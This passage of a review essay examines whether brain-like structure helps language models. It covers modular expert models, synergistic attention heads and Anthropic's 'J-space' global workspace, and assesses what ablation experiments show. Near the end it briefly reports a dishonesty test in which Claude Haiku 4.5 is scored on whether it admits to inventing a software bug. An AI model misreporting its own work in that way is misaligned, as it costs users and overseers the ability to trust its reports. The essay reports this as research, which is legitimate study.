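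The grouping may also have carried some information from GPT-4o, whose labels sorted the phrases by meaning. The random version had the same text without this sorting. For the last row of the table, the researchers used intuition to choose which expert to remove for each benchmark, and the ordinary model had no expert to remove.

On the website for the published version, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) report extending the method to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They say that MiCRo matches or outperforms comparable models on reasoning, and that its choices in classic psychological experiments were more like people's.

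### Removing single experts

The experts in MiCRo do different jobs, which the labelled examples gave them from the start. Béna and Goodman found that dense connections within modules often fail to produce such specialisation. When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the logic expert, scores on two mathematics tests fell sharply, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. Without the language expert, performance on most tests dropped to around chance, probably because the early layers send most tokens to that expert whatever the subject.

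The results were less clear-cut on broader tests. Removing the world expert also hurt performance on questions the researchers had classed as social, and the effects in the OLMo version were unclear. Many questions need several abilities at once, so we wouldn't expect every loss to be limited to one domain.

The researchers also adapted the tests that neuroscientists use to locate networks in a person's brain. The language test picked out units mostly in the language expert, and the multiple demand test picked out units mostly in the logic expert. The theory of mind test did not pick out the social expert, perhaps because that test used only ten pairs of stimuli. This is evidence that the language and logic experts have similar functions to the brain networks they were assigned to, but it doesn't show that their activity matches the brain's.

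*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reports that prompting or fine-tuning a language model towards one cognitive domain made it match the corresponding brain system better than models specialised in other domains did. The result held for three base models and three fMRI datasets, and changes unrelated to cognition had no comparable effect. The models' overall ability to predict brain activity hardly changed. Specialising in a type of thinking can therefore make a model more like a particular brain system without any training on brain data. This means a match between an expert and a brain network may result from the division of labour rather than cause its benefits.

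### Brain networks and other divisions of labour

MiCRo is fairly good evidence that a coherent division of labour works better than a random one in small language models. It also shows that a workable division can come from neuroscience. But a designer who knew nothing about the brain might well have thought of separating language, logic, social reasoning and general knowledge. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that their method would suit any meaningful division, such as by technical subject or by language.

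Ordinary mixture-of-experts models divide work very differently. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts in ERNIE-4.5, a 21-billion-parameter language model. One responds to separators in code and mathematics, another to fragments of chemical and geological names, and another to the middle parts of long proper nouns. None of these roles resembles that of a brain network. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* reports that the apparent modularity of the experts in Command A+ mostly disappeared in a preregistered causal test. Large models can evidently be useful without the clear specialisation that MiCRo's training produces.

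Clear specialisation may have advantages other than accuracy. The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near full performance* describes EMO, a mixture of experts designed to be modular. With all 128 experts, EMO only matched a standard mixture trained in the same way. With 16, it lost about three percentage points, while the standard model lost 10 to 15. A developer who needs a model for one purpose could keep only a small part of EMO. MiCRo allows something similar on a small scale, since a developer can remove its social expert when the task is mathematics.

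To find out whether the brain's divisions work better than others, researchers could train Brain-MoE's experts on the same questions grouped in different ways. One version would use the fMRI labels, another the four cognitive domains of MiCRo, and a third the groups found by an algorithm that sorts questions by content. Each version would need the same total number of weights and the same freedom to adjust A. If the fMRI labels gave the highest accuracy, designers would have a reason to consult brain recordings when they divide up a model. If sorting by content did just as well, they could get the same benefit without brain recordings.

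## Brain-like components inside language models and what happens when they are removed

The experts in Brain-MoE and MiCRo resemble brain networks because their designers gave them the roles of those networks. Two studies from 2026 found brain-like components in language models that weren't designed to have them. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues identified a group of attention heads that combine information in a way that single heads don't, while Gurnee and colleagues found a small set of activity patterns that many parts of a model use. Damaging these components harms the model more than damaging other parts does. However, neither study shows that the components matter because they resemble the brain.

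### Synergy and redundancy

Suppose two people each toss a fair coin and you want to know whether the results differ. Knowing one result doesn't help, because the chance that they differ is still one half, but knowing both gives you the answer. Checking whether two results differ is an operation called exclusive-or, and the information here is synergistic, meaning that it is available only from both sources together. If both people instead report the same toss, you can learn the result from either report, and the information is redundant.

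The total information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, give about a target Y has four parts:

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

The total is 1 bit in both examples, but all of it is synergistic in the exclusive-or example and all of it is redundant with two reports of the same toss.

Researchers can measure the total information and the information from each source alone, but these three measurements can't determine the four unknown parts, so they have to choose a definition for one of them. A common choice is to define redundancy by taking the smaller of the two sources' information about each possible outcome and averaging these amounts. This definition can give odd results. If Y is the pair of results from two separate coins, it gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, although the coins have nothing in common. Measured amounts of synergy therefore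 depend partly on the definition.

### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied an extension of this method to attention heads. They gave each model 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to creative writing, and recorded the size of every head's output at each of 100 response tokens. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information persisted from one token to the next in synergistic form and how much in redundant form.

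For each head, they averaged these amounts over all the pairs that included it, then ranked the heads from lowest to highest on each average. A head's score is its synergy rank minus its redundancy rank. In a model with 100 heads, a head ranked 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy scores 70.

Heads in the middle layers scored highest, while those in early and late layers were mainly redundant. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and in DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model in which the researchers compared experts instead of heads. They call the middle group the synergistic core.

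In 2022, Luppi and colleagues used a similar method on the human brain. They found a synergistic core in the default mode and executive control networks, while redundancy dominated in areas that handle sensation and movement. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare these sensory and motor areas with a model's early and late layers, which are closest to its input and output. In both brains and models, the graph of synergistic links has higher global efficiency than the graph of redundant links, which is more modular.

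The resemblance is broad, because it doesn't match any head with a brain region, and many layered systems might have a middle that differs from both ends. The researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, which makes the shapes easy to compare but hides the size of the differences between layers.

The researchers examined checkpoints of Pythia-1B to find out whether the core comes from the transformer architecture. At the earliest checkpoints, the scores showed no pattern across the layers, and the peak in the middle formed gradually. Training therefore produces the core, at least in this model. The researchers suggest that the core may be a marker of learned competence, but the timing is weak evidence for this because so much else changes during training.

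### Damaging the core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then switched off heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the effect with switching them off in random order. They measured how far the model's predictions moved:

divergence = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the intact and damaged models give to token x. In all four models tested, predictions changed more when the synergistic heads were removed first. But divergence measures how much predictions change, not whether they get worse. If a word's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the drop adds the same amount to the divergence whether the word was right or wrong.

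Researchers measured skill directly with MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. They added random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads, the most redundant heads or a random selection. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the synergistic heads and least when it was in the redundant ones.

Damaging randomly chosen heads controls for the number of heads damaged but not for their position. Synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while random ones are spread throughout the model. The middle layers might matter more for mathematics for reasons unrelated to synergy. A better control would damage random heads from the same layers.

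Part of the result is also predictable from the definition of redundancy. If several heads hold the same information, the model can lose one and still have that information, as the researchers point out. We would expect a part with no substitute to matter in any system, whether or not it resembled a brain.

### Training only the core

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned only half of the heads in a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They chose the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, and trained each version five times.

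The choice of which heads to update made no significant difference in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for correct answers, updating the synergistic half gave the best results on MATH. The advantage, measured as Hedges' g (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs), was about 1.4 over random heads and 5.0 over redundant heads.

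The advantage was large compared with the variation between runs, but these numbers don't measure how much accuracy improved. If accuracy typically varied by half a percentage point between runs, a g of 1.4 would be an advantage of only 0.7 points. With five runs in each group, a g of 1.4 would also be barely statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04 on a standard test).

The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning helps a model to generalise, and that generalising requires synergy, while supervised fine-tuning encourages it to memorise. But the two experiments also used different training data, so the type of training may not explain the difference. As in the damage tests, random heads from the same layers would have been a better control. The middle layers may just be the best place to fine-tune a model for mathematics.

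### How Anthropic found the J-space

Global workspace theory describes the brain as many specialised systems that work largely separately and in parallel. Information becomes available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action when it enters a small shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other systems.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, the company where they work. People can usually put the contents of their workspace into words. The researchers therefore searched for activity that makes the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They calculated

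J = average of (change in final activity / small change in activity at an earlier layer)

They averaged across 1,000 texts, so J captures what a pattern of activity generally disposes the model to say, not its effect in one sentence. Combining J with the weights that convert final activity into word scores gives one direction of activity for each token in the vocabulary. The J-space consists of the patterns made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. It held meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers, which overlaps with the synergistic core's location.

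The J-space often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared there before the model answered "8". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that the J-space might, like a scoreboard, display what is happening without affecting it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", and the answer changed to "6". Similar swaps produced the expected new answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

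The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the model's activity. For 90 questions, they built a representation of the unspoken concept without using J, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically held only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer to 61% of the questions. Swapping the outside part changed 28% of the answers, and only 6% when they kept the concept's J-space activity fixed. This is a good control because both parts represent the same concept.

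### Abilities lost and kept without the J-space

To block the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at every token across a range of layers. They kept the directions for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply preventing it from outputting its answer. The table shows the effects on most of their 14 tasks.

| Little or no loss | Large loss |
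|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions without options |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Multi-step reasoning |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| | Decoding a simple cipher |
| | Writing sonnets |

On the tasks where its performance dropped sharply, the model did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact. Its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. But it did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out the steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

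The researchers conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning but not automatic processing. In another experiment that supports this, they gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It still wrote fluent Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage.

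Difficulty producing new text could also explain the task results. The J-space consists of directions that make the model say particular words, so removing it might cause this difficulty. The researchers' precaution protects only likely next tokens, not words the model is preparing to use later. Multiple-choice and trivia questions both test knowledge, but only the trivia questions require the model to produce the answer itself. Most of the tasks in the right-hand column also require this. This explanation can't account for the "spider" and "Spanish" experiments, but it makes the list of lost abilities weaker evidence about reasoning.

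### How closely the J-space matches the brain's workspace

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the J-space with the version of the theory they helped develop. They find a close resemblance on the first four features in the table and a partial one on the rest.

| Feature | Workspace in the brain | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Reportability | People can describe its contents | The model can name its contents |
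| Selectivity | Holds a small part of what the brain processes | Holds a small part of the model's activity |
| Broadcast | Long-range connections to many areas | Unusually strong connections to many parts of the model |
| Flexible use | Needed for deliberate tasks, not routine ones | Similar |
| Sudden entry | Activity jumps once a stimulus passes a threshold | Some evidence |
| Capacity | Three or four items in working memory | About 25 active directions, but fewer separate ideas |
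| Dedicated cells | Neurons with long fibres, according to the theory | None |
| Feedback loops | Sustain activity over time | Largely absent |

Reportability is weak evidence of a resemblance, because Gurnee and colleagues used it to find the J-space. The other close matches are stronger evidence because the search didn't guarantee them.

After discussing a draft with Dehaene and Naccache, the Anthropic team ran further tests. In one, they blended the input for two country names in varying proportions. Activity in early layers followed the proportions smoothly, but from about 38% of the way through the model it switched sharply between the two countries. This resembles the sudden entry of information into the brain's workspace. In another test, the model read lists of unrelated words. Only about six were in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer, so its capacity may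 be closer to a person's than the figure of 25 suggests.

The model's structure still differs from the brain's. The J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model's activity, and information passes through the layers in one direction. Dehaene and Naccache note that successive layers can partly substitute for feedback loops, and that the model can also reuse its own output as it writes.

It is less clear how widely the findings apply. The newsletter *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports that Erik Hoel, a critic of the study, found no clear division into early, workspace and late layers when Anthropic's code was run on openly available models. It adds that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had a more positive result when trying to replicate the findings on such a model. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda calls the method an imperfect approximation but thinks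 it has found something significant. He takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain and says the discovery is useful whether or not the comparison holds.

### From reliance on a component to the benefit of brain-likeness

Ablation shows that a trained model relies on a component, but not that models need that component to perform well. Suppose a model with a synergistic core scores 60% on a mathematics test, and disabling the core lowers its score to 20%. A second model, trained on the same data, has no such core and also scores 60%. The first model relies on its core but performs no better than the second. Similarly, silencing grid-like units made Banino and colleagues' navigation agent perform worse, but most of the networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained learned to track position without them.

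Ablation also can't show that a component matters *because* it resembles the brain. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues selected heads whose information is hard to replace, and Gurnee and colleagues selected directions that affect the model's words. Removing components with either property would probably harm any system. Training a model to lose information that predicts brain activity has the same problem, since that information may be useful for other reasons.

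Researchers could test whether more brain-like heads are more useful by comparing heads in the same layers that are equally synergistic and affect the output equally strongly, but differ in how well they predict activity in the brain's synergistic core. If removing the more brain-like heads did more harm on new tasks, resemblance to the brain would help predict a head's usefulness beyond what the other measures predict. Some other difference between the heads could still be the cause.

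Two training experiments improved language models, but neither showed that making a component more brain-like helps. Training the synergistic heads improved mathematics, but the study doesn't establish that the heads became more synergistic or more brain-like. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to discuss ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. In a test of whether it would admit to inventing a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect during the test. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection from its J-space raised the score to 0.22, but doing the same in the original model made no difference. The J-space contents therefore helped to produce the improvement, but the training changed which concepts were active without changing how closely the J-space resembled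 a brain's workspace.

A direct test would require training language models from scratch with the same size, data and amount of computation. One group would have an extra loss that increased synergy in the middle layers, as in the brain comparison. A second group, the control, would have the same total increase in synergy, but spread evenly over all the layers or concentrated in the first and last layers. A third group would have no extra loss. Researchers would train each version several times and test it on unfamiliar problems. If the first group did best, the brain-like arrangement would have an advantage beyond that of synergy itself. If the first two groups outperformed the third by the same amount, synergy would be useful but its placement would not matter.

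Researchers could test the workspace in a similar way, by adding feedback loops that sustain the J-space's contents over time. The control would have loops of the same size that sustain other activity. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues only used fine-tuning in their own training experiments because full pretraining would have required too much computation, so a first test would probably have to use small models.
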